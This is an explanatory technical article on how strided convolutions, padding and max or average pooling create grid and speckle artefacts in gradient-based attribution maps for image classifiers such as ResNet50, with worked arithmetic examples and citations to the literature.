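# Architectural sources of high-frequency artefacts in backpropagated image attributions

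## What backpropagated attributions are and why their fine detail is in doubt

An attribution map is an image-sized array that scores how much each pixel mattered to a neural network's output. A common way to make one is backpropagation, which works backward through the layers to compute the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel. The resulting map is usually covered in fine speckle, and in some networks it also shows a regular grid. Some of this texture comes from the photograph and what the network has learned, but some comes from the layout of the layers, especially those that reduce resolution, and carries no information about the photograph.

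Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) show a typical case in *SmoothGrad*. They ran a photograph of a gazelle through an image classifier and computed how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the "gazelle" score. In the resulting map, the bright dots that mark large derivatives are scattered and only roughly match the regions a person would pick out.

A method that hides parts of the image gives a much smoother map. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) makes each mask by drawing a random 7×7 grid of zeros and ones and enlarging it to 224×224 pixels, with soft transitions between cells. It then darkens the photograph where the mask is low and records the classifier's score. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. For ResNet50, a widely used classifier, *RISE* averages over 8,000 masks.

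The smooth map's smoothness comes from the method, so it isn't evidence that the speckle is error. Each mask cell is 32 pixels wide, so the map can hardly show finer detail, even if the network relies on it. Coarse methods also produce artefacts. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients only down to the last convolutional layer, produces a small map and enlarges it. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) traces the square blocks in such maps to a 7×7 grid enlarged by a factor of 32, not to any object in the picture.

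White-box methods use the inside of the network, typically its gradient. Black-box methods such as RISE only change the input and observe the output. The practical difference is speed. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) took 0.78 seconds to make raw gradient maps for 100 photographs and 626 seconds to make RISE maps for as many. They also found that white-box maps had more high-frequency power than black-box maps, and that benchmark scores improved after some of it was filtered out.

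### From gradient to map

For an image x with class score f(x), the input gradient is the list of derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ, where each xᵢ is the value of one colour channel at one pixel. A 224×224 colour photograph has 150,528 of these derivatives, and one forward and one backward pass compute them all. For display, most people take absolute values and cap the few extreme ones, since otherwise the map may be almost entirely black.

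Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model, this product is exactly the pixel's contribution to the score. But a pixel with value zero always gets an attribution of zero, so if black is coded as zero, a black ball on a white background gets no attribution.

Integrated gradients address a different weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with the one-variable function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the output climbs from 0 to 1, but it has levelled off by x = 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, though the input plainly mattered. Their method starts from a baseline x′, such as a black image, averages the gradient along the straight line to x, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

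(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the photograph many times, computes a gradient map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Smilkov and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the average of the signed maps is exactly the gradient of another function, the model's output averaged over the same noise. This is no longer true if one takes absolute values before averaging.

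All these methods build on the input gradient, so whatever the layers do to it affects them all. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad average over different versions of the image, not over neighbouring pixels. If a layer skips the same pixels in every version, those pixels score zero in every map and in the average.

### Convolution, stride and pooling

A convolution slides a small filter over its input and takes a weighted sum at each position. For example, the filter (−1, 1) subtracts each value from its right-hand neighbour. It turns the row 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 5 into 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, where the 2 marks the edge between the 3s and the 5s.

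Stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between one output and the next. With stride 2, the same filter is applied only to the pairs (3, 3), (5, 5) and (5, 5), and the output is 0, 0, 0 because the edge falls between two windows. If the image is shifted one pixel to the left, so that the row begins 3, 5, the output becomes 2, 0, 0 and the layer detects the edge. What the layer detects therefore depends on phase, which is a pixel's row and column number modulo the stride. With stride 2 there are four phases, and the pixel in row 5, column 8 has phase (1, 0).

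Pooling replaces each small window with its maximum or average. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives an example of max pooling with windows of two and a stride of 2. The input 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, but after a shift of one pixel the output is 1, 1, 1, 1. Zhang splits max pooling into two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result. The first step treats all positions alike, so the output depends on the shift only because the second step discards results. Strided convolution discards results in the same way.

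A downsampling layer is one whose output has fewer positions than its input, so in the backward pass the gradient passes from fewer positions to more. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, warned that this can leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient of a convolution, and they suspected that max pooling causes less regular speckle.

### Spatial frequency and aliasing

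Spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across an image. Stripes that repeat every 28 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide have a frequency of 8 cycles per image. The Fourier transform rewrites an image or attribution map as a sum of waves of different frequencies and gives the strength of each. For example, the row of pixel values 5, 3, 5, 3 is a constant 4 plus a wave that alternates +1, −1, +1, −1.

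A pattern on a pixel grid can complete at most one cycle every two pixels. This limit is called the Nyquist frequency, and for an image 224 pixels wide it is 112 cycles per image width. A checkerboard of single pixels alternates at this frequency both horizontally and vertically.

Downsampling lowers the limit. The sampling theorem, which *Frequency Pooling* (2021) applies to pooling layers, requires a sampling rate at least twice the highest frequency present. Keeping every second one of the 224 pixels leaves 112 samples, which can carry at most 56 cycles. A wave of 100 cycles sampled this way gives exactly the same numbers as a wave of 12 cycles (112 − 100), so later layers cannot tell them apart. This folding of high frequencies into low ones is called aliasing, and it also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. The standard precaution is to smooth the signal before discarding samples,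 but Zhang notes that max pooling and strided convolution do not include this step.

### Two meanings of "frequency"

Papers on gradients use "frequency" for two different things. *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a study of how networks learn, calls them image frequency and response frequency. Image frequency, the spatial frequency just described, is how fast values change between neighbouring pixels. Response frequency is how fast the model's output goes up and down as the value of a single pixel changes. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) sorts earlier studies by the same distinction.

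A gradient map can vary rapidly from pixel to pixel even when the output does not vary rapidly as pixel values change, and the reverse is also possible. The model f = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄ + … is linear in every pixel value, but its gradient map alternates between +1 and −1, the highest possible spatial frequency. For f = sin(50(x₁ + x₂ + …)), every pixel has the same derivative, so the map is flat, but the output goes through about eight full cycles as any one pixel goes from 0 to 1.

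The confusion matters most for a result in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025), where Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour prove that the gradient acts as a high-pass filter, strengthening high frequencies relative to low ones. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω·cos(ωx), so a ripple a hundred times smaller than the main wave and a hundred times faster contributes just as much to the derivative. The theorem concerns response frequency, which they warn against confusing with spatial frequency, so it does not directly explain speckled maps. It also holds with or without strides in the network, so it cannot by itself predict a grid.

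It may still account for some of the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivative at one pixel while adding noise to the photograph, too little for a person to see. The derivative changed strongly, although the classifier's answer stayed correct throughout. If neighbouring pixels fluctuate like this more or less independently, any single gradient map will look speckled. SmoothGrad averages over these fluctuations. A grid with a fixed period, however, requires a cause tied to pixel positions, such as a stride.

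Below, plain "frequency" always means spatial frequency, and response frequency keeps its full name.

### Did the layers create it, and does the output depend on it?

Smilkov and colleagues left open whether the noise in their maps reflects how the network classifies or something more superficial. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still called it uncertain whether such noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the limitations of the method. This is hard to resolve partly because it combines two separate questions, whether the layers created the pattern and whether the model's output depends on it.

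It is sometimes clear where a high-frequency pattern in a gradient comes from. In *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) took a 16×16 image of ones, applied a stride-2 convolution with a 2×2 filter whose weights are 1, 1, 1 and −1, summed the output and computed the gradient of that sum with respect to the image. The gradient is a regular grid, with one −1 and three +1s in each 2×2 block. The image was blank, so the grid can only have come from the layer. It still describes how the output depends on the image, because raising a pixel whose gradient is −1 lowers the sum. This particular grid disappears in the usual plot of absolute values.

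All four combinations of answers occur:

- Layers yes, output yes. A 1×1 convolution with stride 2, which *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out in ResNet34 and ResNet50, uses one input position in four, and only those positions receive gradient through it or can affect its result.
- Layers yes, output hardly. Max pooling over two pixels with values 0.50 and 0.51 passes the whole gradient to the larger and none to the smaller, though raising the smaller by 0.05 would lift the result by 0.04.
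- Layers no, output yes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe a neuron that responds mostly to fur texture, and an attribution map for it could rightly show fine detail that follows the hairs in a photograph.
- Layers no, output no. Gradient times input can show a sharp edge that comes straight from the photograph, Smilkov and colleagues note, even where the gradient itself has none.

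Even with max-pooling, a raw gradient is by definition the model's true sensitivity to infinitely small changes, so in that narrow sense the output depends on every pattern in it. The dispute is about changes large enough to matter, for which the gradient is only an approximation. Some white-box methods don't measure even the sensitivity to infinitely small changes. Guided backpropagation, for example, discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, so its map is no longer the derivative of the output. Sarpong and Commey cite the finding that such maps look much the same after researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers.

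Much of the literature explains where the high frequencies in the gradient come from and assumes that this also settles whether the model depends on them. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), for example, attributes the poor performance of gradient methods on convolutional networks to pooling and describes the high frequencies as noise to filter out. Pooling may well be the cause, but the model could still respond to the patterns it produces. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert adjusted an image step by step to excite a chosen neuron, the image filled with meaningless high-frequency patterns that the network responded to strongly. They blamed these patterns mainly on strided convolutions and pooling.

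## How strided convolutions put grid patterns into the gradient

A strided convolution leaves a grid in the gradient because some pixels are multiplied by more of the filter's weights than their neighbours. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah made this argument in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. Ten years later, Shu (2026) treats it as a known effect in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*. The argument uses only arithmetic, and with it one can predict a grid's spacing and position from a network's list of layers before computing any map.

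### The backward pass in one dimension

Take a row of pixels x[0], x[1], x[2] and so on, and a filter with weights w[0], w[1] and so on. With stride s, output number m of the layer is

y[m] = Σⱼ w[j] · x[sm + j]

For a filter with three weights a, b, c and a stride of 2, the first outputs are

y[0] = a·x[0] + b·x[1] + c·x[2]

y[1] = a·x[2] + b·x[3] + c·x[4]

y[2] = a·x[4] + b·x[5] + c·x[6]

Let g[m] be the derivative of the network's output f with respect to y[m]. The backward pass has already computed these numbers when it reaches the layer. Pixel x[3] occurs only in y[1], with weight b, so its gradient is b·g[1]. Pixel x[2] occurs in y[0] with weight c and in y[1] with weight a, so its gradient is c·g[0] + a·g[1]. In general,

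∂f/∂x[n] = Σₘ g[m] · w[n − sm]

where any weight outside the filter counts as zero.

This formula is equivalent to inserting s − 1 zeros between neighbouring incoming gradients and convolving the resulting row with the filter at stride 1. Each incoming gradient adds a scaled copy of (a, b, c) across the pixels. The copies start s pixels apart and add up where they overlap. *Generating images with recurrent adversarial networks* (2016) derives the same result, that the gradient of a strided convolution is a convolution on an upsampled signal.

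The operation is usually called transposed convolution, for reasons Dumoulin and Visin (2016) explain in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. A convolution multiplies its input by a matrix whose rows hold the filter's weights. For five pixels and two outputs, the rows are (a, b, c, 0, 0) and (0, 0, a, b, c). The backward pass multiplies by the transpose of this matrix, so each pixel's gradient uses the weights in one column: a for the first pixel, b for the second, c and a for the third, b for the fourth, and c for the fifth. In two dimensions, a 3×3 filter with stride 2 turns a 5×5 input into a 2×2 output. In the backward pass, inserting a row and a column of zeros in the middle of the 2×2 gradient makes it 3×3, and padding it with zeros and convolving gives a 5×5 gradient. Real software skips the multiplications by zero, which doesn't change the result.

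Suppose every incoming gradient equals 1. Away from the edges, each even pixel gets a + c and each odd pixel gets b. The averaging filter (1, 1, 1)/3 therefore gives alternating values of 2/3 and 1/3, a stripe pattern with a period of two pixels, while (1, 2, 1)/4 gives 1/2 everywhere.

The filters also give different results when the incoming gradients vary. If the gradients are 1, 3 and 2, the five pixels in the middle get 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.25 and 1 with (1, 2, 1)/4, which is half of what linear interpolation would give. With (1, 1, 1)/3, the same pixels get 0.33, 1.33, 1, 1.67 and 0.67, which rise and fall twice although the incoming gradients rise and fall only once.

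### How many weights reach each pixel

The weight w[j] is applied only to pixels at positions sm + j. With stride 2, a and c therefore fall on even pixels and b on odd ones. Signal-processing engineers call these subsets of the weights the polyphase components of the filter. Vetterli, Kovačević and Goyal (2014), in *Foundations of Signal Processing*, show that inserting zeros and then filtering gives the same result as running several shorter filters on the original signal, one for each phase, and interleaving their outputs. Neighbouring pixels in a gradient map thus get their values from different filters that share no weights.

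With a filter of width k and stride s, an input position at phase r (from 0 to s − 1) receives gradient through (k − r)/s weights, rounded up. In two dimensions, the number of weights is the row count times the column count.

| Filter | Weights per phase along one axis | Weights per phase in two dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3, stride 2 | 2, 1 | 4, 2, 2, 1 |
| 7×7, stride 2 | 4, 3 | 16, 12, 12, 9 |
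| 1×1, stride 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2×2, stride 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 4×4, stride 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 |

If all weights are equal and the incoming gradient is constant, the pixels' brightness is proportional to these counts, so with a 3×3 filter the brightest pixel in each group of four is four times as bright as the dimmest. Real filters have positive and negative weights that partly cancel. For random weights with an average of zero, the typical size of a sum grows with the square root of the count, so the ratio falls from 4:1 to 2:1 for the 3×3 filter and from 16:9 to 4:3 for the 7×7 filter.

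Padding shifts the pattern. ResNet50 starts with a 7×7 convolution of stride 2 and adds three pixels of padding on each side, so the phase with 16 weights consists of the odd rows and odd columns, counting from zero. These counts do not hold near the borders, where fewer windows cover each pixel. When the steps of the filter do not fit the input exactly, the last row and column may fall outside every window, as Dumoulin and Visin point out, and those pixels then get a gradient of exactly zero.

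ResNet34 and ResNet50, discussed earlier, use 1×1 convolutions with stride 2. Each block in these residual networks has a main path of several convolutions and a parallel shortcut, and in blocks that halve the resolution, the 1×1 convolution is on the shortcut. The positions it skips still receive gradient through the main path. If the main path halves the resolution with a 3×3 filter and one pixel of padding, the positions that the shortcut reaches are exactly those that receive gradient through only one of the filter's weights, the fewest of any position. The two routes complement each other in this way, but they have separate weights, so their summed gradient is uniform only by chance. If both routes used a stride-2 1×1 convolution, three in four positions would receive no gradient.

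An experiment on reconstructing images suggests that networks with similar strides give more weight to the same pixels. In *How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) tried to reconstruct photographs from the activations of a hidden layer of ResNet50, using either plain gradient descent on the pixels or an image generator. They then measured how closely each reconstruction's activations in a second network matched those of the original photograph, with 1 being a perfect match. For photographs of animals and the second stage of ResNet50, gradient descent scored 0.93 and the generator 0.88 when the second network was ResNet34. When it was VGG19, which has no strided convolutions, gradient descent scored 0.67 and the generator 0.72. They attribute this kind of reversal to the strided convolutions that ResNet34 and ResNet50 share, but the two ResNets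 are alike in other ways too, so the strides may not be the whole explanation.

### The grid as a spatial frequency

Inserting a zero after each value of a constant gradient adds a component at the Nyquist frequency. For example, 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which is a constant of 1/2 plus a wave at that frequency, alternating between +1/2 and −1/2.

The backward pass of a convolution with stride s inserts s − 1 zeros between neighbouring gradient values. The textbook chapter *Upsampling and Downsampling* shows that inserting zeros this way squeezes the spectrum by a factor of s and repeats it s times. The repeats, called spectral copies, are centred on multiples of 1/s cycles per pixel and include a copy of every wave in the incoming gradient. For an image 224 pixels wide and a stride of 2, a wave with 12 cycles across the image gains an equally strong copy with 100 cycles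 (112 − 12). With a stride of 4, a constant gradient produces copies at 56 and 112 cycles.

In audio, such copies are audible. *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) describes networks whose internal upsampling layers turn a constant offset into steady tones. In its example, the tones lie at multiples of 8 kHz, the sampling rate before upsampling.

After the zeros are in place, the filter strengthens or weakens each wave according to its frequency response,

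W(φ) = Σⱼ w[j] · e^(−2πiφj)

where φ is the frequency in cycles per pixel. At frequency zero this is the plain sum of the weights, a + b + c. At half a cycle per pixel, the weights enter with alternating signs, which gives a − b + c. For a constant incoming gradient of 1 and a stride of 2, the gradient at pixel n is therefore

(a + b + c)/2 + (−1)ⁿ · (a − b + c)/2

This is a + c for even n and b for odd n, as before. The difference between even and odd pixels, a − b + c, measures the strength of the grid. It is 1/3 for (1, 1, 1)/3 and 0 for (1, 2, 1)/4. Similarly, for the wave with 12 cycles, the copy at 100 cycles is 31% as strong as the wave itself after (1, 1, 1)/3 and 3% as strong after (1, 2, 1)/4.

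A filter removes the copies only if it is low-pass, and training does not guarantee that. *The Devil is in the Upsampling* (2023), a study of image denoising, makes this point about networks that enlarge images. Nearest-neighbour and bilinear enlargement also amount to inserting zeros and filtering, but their filters are fixed and always low-pass, whereas a transposed convolution's filter is learned. A classifier learns filters that extract useful features in the forward pass. Many of these are edge detectors, which respond strongly to high frequencies and so let the copies through in the backward pass.

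A 1×1 filter is a single number per pair of channels, so it scales all frequencies equally (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021, *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*). The shortcuts of residual networks therefore pass every spectral copy at full strength. The 7×7 filters at the start of ResNet50 are wide enough to act as low-pass filters, but their width doesn't guarantee that they do.

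### Aliasing and the grid are the same effect in two directions

When the alternating row +1, −1, +1, −1 passes forward through the stride-2 layer, every window starts on an even pixel, so every output is a − b + c. The highest-frequency pattern the pixel grid can represent becomes a constant, which is the most extreme form of aliasing. With the kernel (1, 1, 1)/3, the output is 1/3 everywhere, the same as for a flat image of brightness 1/3. With (1, 2, 1)/4, the output is zero, so the kernel removes the pattern instead of aliasing it.

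The number a − b + c determines both the size of this leak and the strength of the grid in the gradient, because subsampling and zero insertion are transposes of each other. Subsampling turns x[0], x[1], x[2], x[3], x[4] into x[0], x[2], x[4], and zero insertion turns x[0], x[1], x[2] into x[0], 0, x[1], 0, x[2]. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sampling rate change operations* writes both as matrices of zeros and ones. Mathematicians call such a pair adjoint, and *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) also uses the term for upsampling and downsampling, apart from a scaling factor.

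For any image x, any incoming gradient g and the layer's matrix C, adjointness means that

g · (Cx) = (Cᵀg) · x

where the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Let x be the alternating row and g a row of M ones. The left side adds up M outputs of a − b + c each. The right side adds up the gradient map with alternating signs, which gives M(a + c) for the even pixels minus M·b for the odd ones. Both sides equal M(a − b + c), so a layer cannot have one effect without the other.

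The same link holds at every frequency. *Walrus* (2025), a paper on a model that simulates fluids and other materials, writes a strided convolution exactly as a sum over frequencies. Leaving out constant factors, with N input positions, M = N/s outputs, and capital letters for spectra, it reads

Y[k] = W[k]·X[k] + W[k + M]·X[k + M] + … + W[k + (s − 1)M]·X[k + (s − 1)M]

Each output frequency k is a mix of s input frequencies, weighted by the filter's response at each one. The backward pass uses the same connections and weights in reverse, so it spreads a gradient wave of frequency k over those s input frequencies. Because the forward pass folds a wave of 100 cycles into one of 12, the backward pass gives a 12-cycle gradient wave a copy at 100 cycles.

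A grid in the gradient therefore reflects the network's sensitivity to alternating patterns in the image, not an error in backpropagation. Adding a faint alternating pattern of strength ε to the image changes every output of the layer by ε(a − b + c), which affects the later layers. To first order, the final score changes by ε times the alternating part of the gradient map.

Odena and colleagues suggested that if the derivative is concentrated on a small share of the pixels, tiny changes to those pixels could have outsized effects, which might make the network easier to fool deliberately. They did not test this.

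### When the gradient is flat

Odena and colleagues started with networks that generate images. These networks use transposed convolutions in the forward pass to enlarge a small image, and each point of the small image contributes to a square of points in the large one. If the filter width is not divisible by the stride, the squares overlap unevenly. With width 3 and stride 2, some positions along a line get twice as many contributions as others, and in two dimensions some get four times as many. Odena and colleagues then extended the argument to the backward pass and supported it with experiments on generators and on the networks that train them.

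Choosing a filter width divisible by the stride gives each phase the same number of weights, but a grid pattern can remain because the gradient depends on the sum of those weights. With a 2×2 filter and stride 2, each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so a constant incoming gradient produces tiled copies of the filter. In the blank-image example of Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), the single −1 in the filter reappears in every 2×2 block. The patch embedding at the start of a vision transformer tiles its filters in the same way. With a width of 4 and stride 2, the two sums are a + c and b + d, which can also differ. Odena and colleagues observed that generators with evenly overlapping filters still learned weights that produced artefacts, though milder ones.

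Conversely, (1, 2, 1)/4 has uneven counts but a flat gradient. The counts in the table are a good first guess before looking at a network's weights. For a particular trained layer, it is better to add up the weights of each phase.

A constant input gives a constant output if and only if the weights of every phase have the same sum. For a filter with weights a, b and c and stride 2, that means a + c = b. Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya (2019), in *Checkerboard artifacts free convolutional neural networks*, take this condition from 1990s engineering research on systems that change the sampling rate of a signal, some of it by Kiya.

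When designing filters, it is useful to know that a filter meets this condition if and only if it can be made by convolving some other filter with a box of s equal weights. For stride 2 the box is (1, 1), and convolving it with itself gives (1, 2, 1). The filter (1, 1, 1) can't be made from (1, 1) in this way, so it produces a grid at stride 2. It produces no grid at stride 3, where the box is (1, 1, 1) itself. The condition works because the box's frequency response is zero at 1/s, 2/s, ..., (s − 1)/s cycles per pixel, which are the frequencies where zero insertion puts the copies of a constant signal.

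Kinoshita and Kiya (2020), in *Fixed smooth convolutional layer for avoiding checkerboard artifacts in CNNs*, extend the condition to two dimensions using an s×s box of weights and call it necessary and sufficient. It is sufficient for a constant gradient, but not necessary. For example, at stride 2, the weights of a 3×3 filter with the rows (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) sum to 1 in each of the four phases, but the filter cannot be written as a 2×2 box convolved with another filter.

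Trained layers rarely meet the condition. For a 3×3 filter with stride 2, it imposes three equations on the nine weights, and the training objective does not reward satisfying them. Kinoshita and Kiya trained a small classifier on 32×32 photographs, sent a constant gradient backward through its second convolution, and got a checkerboard pattern. Sugawara and colleagues found the same kind of pattern in the gradients at the first downsampling layer of a 110-layer residual network. In both studies, building the box filter into the network removed the pattern.

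The weights in these sums also partly reflect the network's layout. Alsallakh, Wang and colleagues averaged the 3×3 filters in each layer of a ResNet50 trained on 224×224 images in *Debugging the Internals of Convolutional Networks*. The average filter was lopsided in the stride-2 layers because these layers use the padding at the top and left of their input but skip it at the bottom and right, so the top and left weights are applied to more zeros during training. The lopsidedness disappeared in a network trained on 225×225 images, where the steps fit the padded input exactly.

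A filter that meets the condition produces a flat gradient only when the incoming gradient is constant, as Sugawara and colleagues stress. In a real network the incoming gradient varies from place to place, partly because each ReLU blocks it wherever the unit was inactive for that image. Suppose its values are independent random numbers with an average of zero. With (1, 2, 1)/4, an even pixel receives a quarter of one value plus a quarter of another, while an odd pixel receives half of a single value. The two values at an even pixel sometimes partly cancel, so the gradient at odd pixels is typically about 1.4 times as large in magnitude. The signed map has no regular stripes on average, but the usual map of absolute values still shows a faint grid.

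Real layers also have many filters, such as the 64 in the first layer of ResNet50. Each pixel's gradient is the sum of their contributions, weighted by incoming gradients that depend on the image and the chosen class. The grids from different filters may reinforce each other for one photograph and nearly cancel for another. The stride sets the grid's period and the positions of its phases, while the weights and the image determine its strength and which phase is brightest.

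### Several strides in a row

ResNet50 halves the resolution five times, from 224 pixels to 7. A layer that works on a coarser grid leaves a coarser pattern, because one step in its input covers several pixels of the image. The pattern's period in pixels is the layer's stride times all the strides between it and the image.

| Step in ResNet50 | Resolution | Period of its grid | Frequency in a 224-pixel image |
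|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 224 to 112 | 2 pixels | 112 cycles |
| Max pooling | 112 to 56 | 4 pixels | 56 cycles |
| Second stage | 56 to 28 | 8 pixels | 28 cycles |
| Third stage | 28 to 14 | 16 pixels | 14 cycles |
| Fourth stage | 14 to 7 | 32 pixels | 7 cycles |

The frequencies in the table are the lowest that each step produces. Multiples of them can also appear, because the later steps of the backward pass make copies of any pattern that reaches them.

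Grid patterns from successive strided layers combine. For example, when a constant gradient of 1 passes back through two layers with the filter (1, 1, 1) and stride 2, it leaves the deeper layer as 2, 1, 2, 1 and the shallower layer as 3, 2, 3, 1, repeating every four pixels. The ratio of the largest value to the smallest grows from 2 to 3, or from 4 to 9 in two dimensions. Odena and colleagues note that stacked layers can in principle cancel each other's artefacts but often compound them.

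Layers with stride 1 can weaken a grid. If the gradient alternates between 2/3 and 1/3 and then passes back through a stride-1 layer with the filter (1, 1, 1)/3, it alternates between 4/9 and 5/9, a third of the original contrast. The same filter keeps 80% of the contrast of a wave with a period of 8 pixels and 95% with a period of 16, so coarse grids from deep layers can remain after smoothing that weakens fine ones much more. A filter with equal weights removes a pattern completely if the pattern's period divides the filter's width. Trained filters seldom have equal weights, and some strengthen the grid. The edge filter (−1, 1), for example, doubles the contrast of an alternating pattern and removes the constant value it varies around.

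The order of the layers also matters. In ResNet50, the strided 7×7 convolution is the first layer, so backpropagation reaches it last and no stride-1 layer follows to smooth its grid pattern. VGG networks start with stride-1 convolutions before they first reduce the resolution, so the finest pattern passes through those convolutions before it reaches the pixels.

Deeper in a residual network, stride-1 convolutions lie between the strided ones, but the blocks that keep the resolution have shortcuts that copy their input unchanged. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that in the forward pass such shortcuts carry high frequencies around any smoothing the convolutions have learned. The gradient flows back through the same shortcuts, so part of each grid bypasses the stride-1 filters and reaches the next strided layer at full strength.

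## How max pooling and average pooling shape the gradient

Pooling layers have no trained weights. Average pooling is a strided convolution with equal weights, so its backward pass uses the same arithmetic as any strided convolution. In max pooling, however, the gradient's path depends on the values in each window, and therefore on the input image.

### A 4×4 example

Pooling with 2×2 windows and a stride of 2 divides a 4×4 input into four windows. In the table below, the top left window holds 1, 3, 4 and 0. Max pooling reduces the input to 4 and 7 in the top row and 5 and 6 in the bottom row. Average pooling reduces it to 2 and 3 in the top row and 2 and 4 in the bottom row. The other two columns give each pixel's gradient when every incoming gradient is 1.

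| Input | Gradient with max pooling | Gradient with average pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 4, 0, 1, 2 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 5, 1, 3, 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |
| 2, 0, 3, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

In the top left window, slightly raising the 4 raises the maximum by the same amount, while a slight change to the 1, the 3 or the 0 has no effect. The largest pixel therefore gets the whole incoming gradient and the other three get zero. The software stores the position of the largest pixel during the forward pass and uses it in the backward pass, according to a PyTorch forum answer to *What is the backward function for a max pooling layer?* In lecture slides, Batra calls a maximum a "gradient router" and a sum a "gradient distributor".

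Average pooling is linear, so its gradient is exact for changes of any size. The gradient of max pooling is valid only until another pixel in the window becomes the largest. If the 3 in the top left window rises to 4.1, the window's whole gradient moves to that pixel, diagonally opposite the previous maximum. Noise too faint to see can cause this wherever a window's two largest values are close, which may explain some of the fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues saw in the derivative at a single pixel.

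### The two spectra

Both gradient maps add up to 4, so both have a mean of ¼. They differ in energy, the average of the squared pixel values, which equals the sum of the squared strengths of all the waves in the map. The mean is the wave of frequency zero, so it contributes (¼)² = 1/16 to the energy of either map. With average pooling, every squared value is 1/16, so the total energy is also 1/16 and all of it lies at frequency zero. With max pooling, a quarter of the squared values are 1 and the rest are 0, so the total energy is ¼ and only a quarter of it lies at frequency zero.

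The positions of the winners determine where the other three quarters go. Suppose the top left corner wins every window. The gradient at row m and column n is then

¼ · [1 + (−1)ᵐ + (−1)ⁿ + (−1)ᵐ⁺ⁿ]

The four terms are a constant, alternating rows, alternating columns and a checkerboard, each with a quarter of the energy. The last three appear in the spectrum as sharp peaks at the Nyquist frequency. Zero insertion in a strided convolution produces the same grid before the filter acts on it.

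Now suppose instead that each window's winner is random, with all four corners equally likely. Let u and v be the vertical and horizontal frequencies in radians per pixel, so that π is the Nyquist frequency. A winner a rows down and b columns across from the window's top left corner, where a and b are 0 or 1, contributes e^(−i(au + bv)) to the wave, apart from a factor for the position of the window. The average over the four corners is

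(1 + e^(−iu))/2 · (1 + e^(−iv))/2

and its squared magnitude is cos²(u/2)·cos²(v/2). Each single contribution has a squared magnitude of 1. The variance is the mean squared magnitude minus the squared magnitude of the mean, so each window adds noise with a power of

1 − cos²(u/2)·cos²(v/2)

The averages cancel between windows except at frequency zero, so no grid peaks remain. For horizontal waves in a layer 224 pixels wide, the noise power is 3% of its maximum at 12 cycles, 15% at 28, 50% at 56 and 100% at 112. It is low at low frequencies because every window receives exactly 1 in total, so the random choice of winner only moves brightness around within a window and can't make a whole region brighter or darker.

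Zhang describes max pooling as two steps, taking the maximum at every position and then subsampling. In the backward pass, undoing the subsampling places the incoming gradients on a regular grid. The maximum step then moves each gradient to the position of the largest value in its window, which may be one pixel to the right, one pixel down or both. Random moves turn the grid into irregular speckle. By contrast, a strided convolution applies the same weights at the same positions in every window, so its grid stays regular.

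These frequencies are measured on the grid of the pooling layer's input, so speckle from a deeper layer is coarser in the image, and so is the grid pattern from a deeper strided convolution.

### When the winners follow a pattern

In real feature maps, the position of the maximum within each pooling window is seldom completely random. Where the values rise steadily toward the bottom right, the maximum is in the bottom right corner of every window, and the gradient forms a regular grid. In a neighbouring region that slopes the other way, the grid has the opposite phase. The speckle from a max pooling layer can therefore contain patches of grid that follow smooth shading in the photograph.

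Exact ties have a similar effect. Boustany (2024), in *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff*, notes that the standard software gives the whole gradient to the first of several equal values. For a window of four ones, it returns the gradient (1, 0, 0, 0), although (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) would be just as valid mathematically. Ties are common in uniform areas of images, such as the backgrounds of MNIST's handwritten digits, where the top left position in every window receives the whole gradient.

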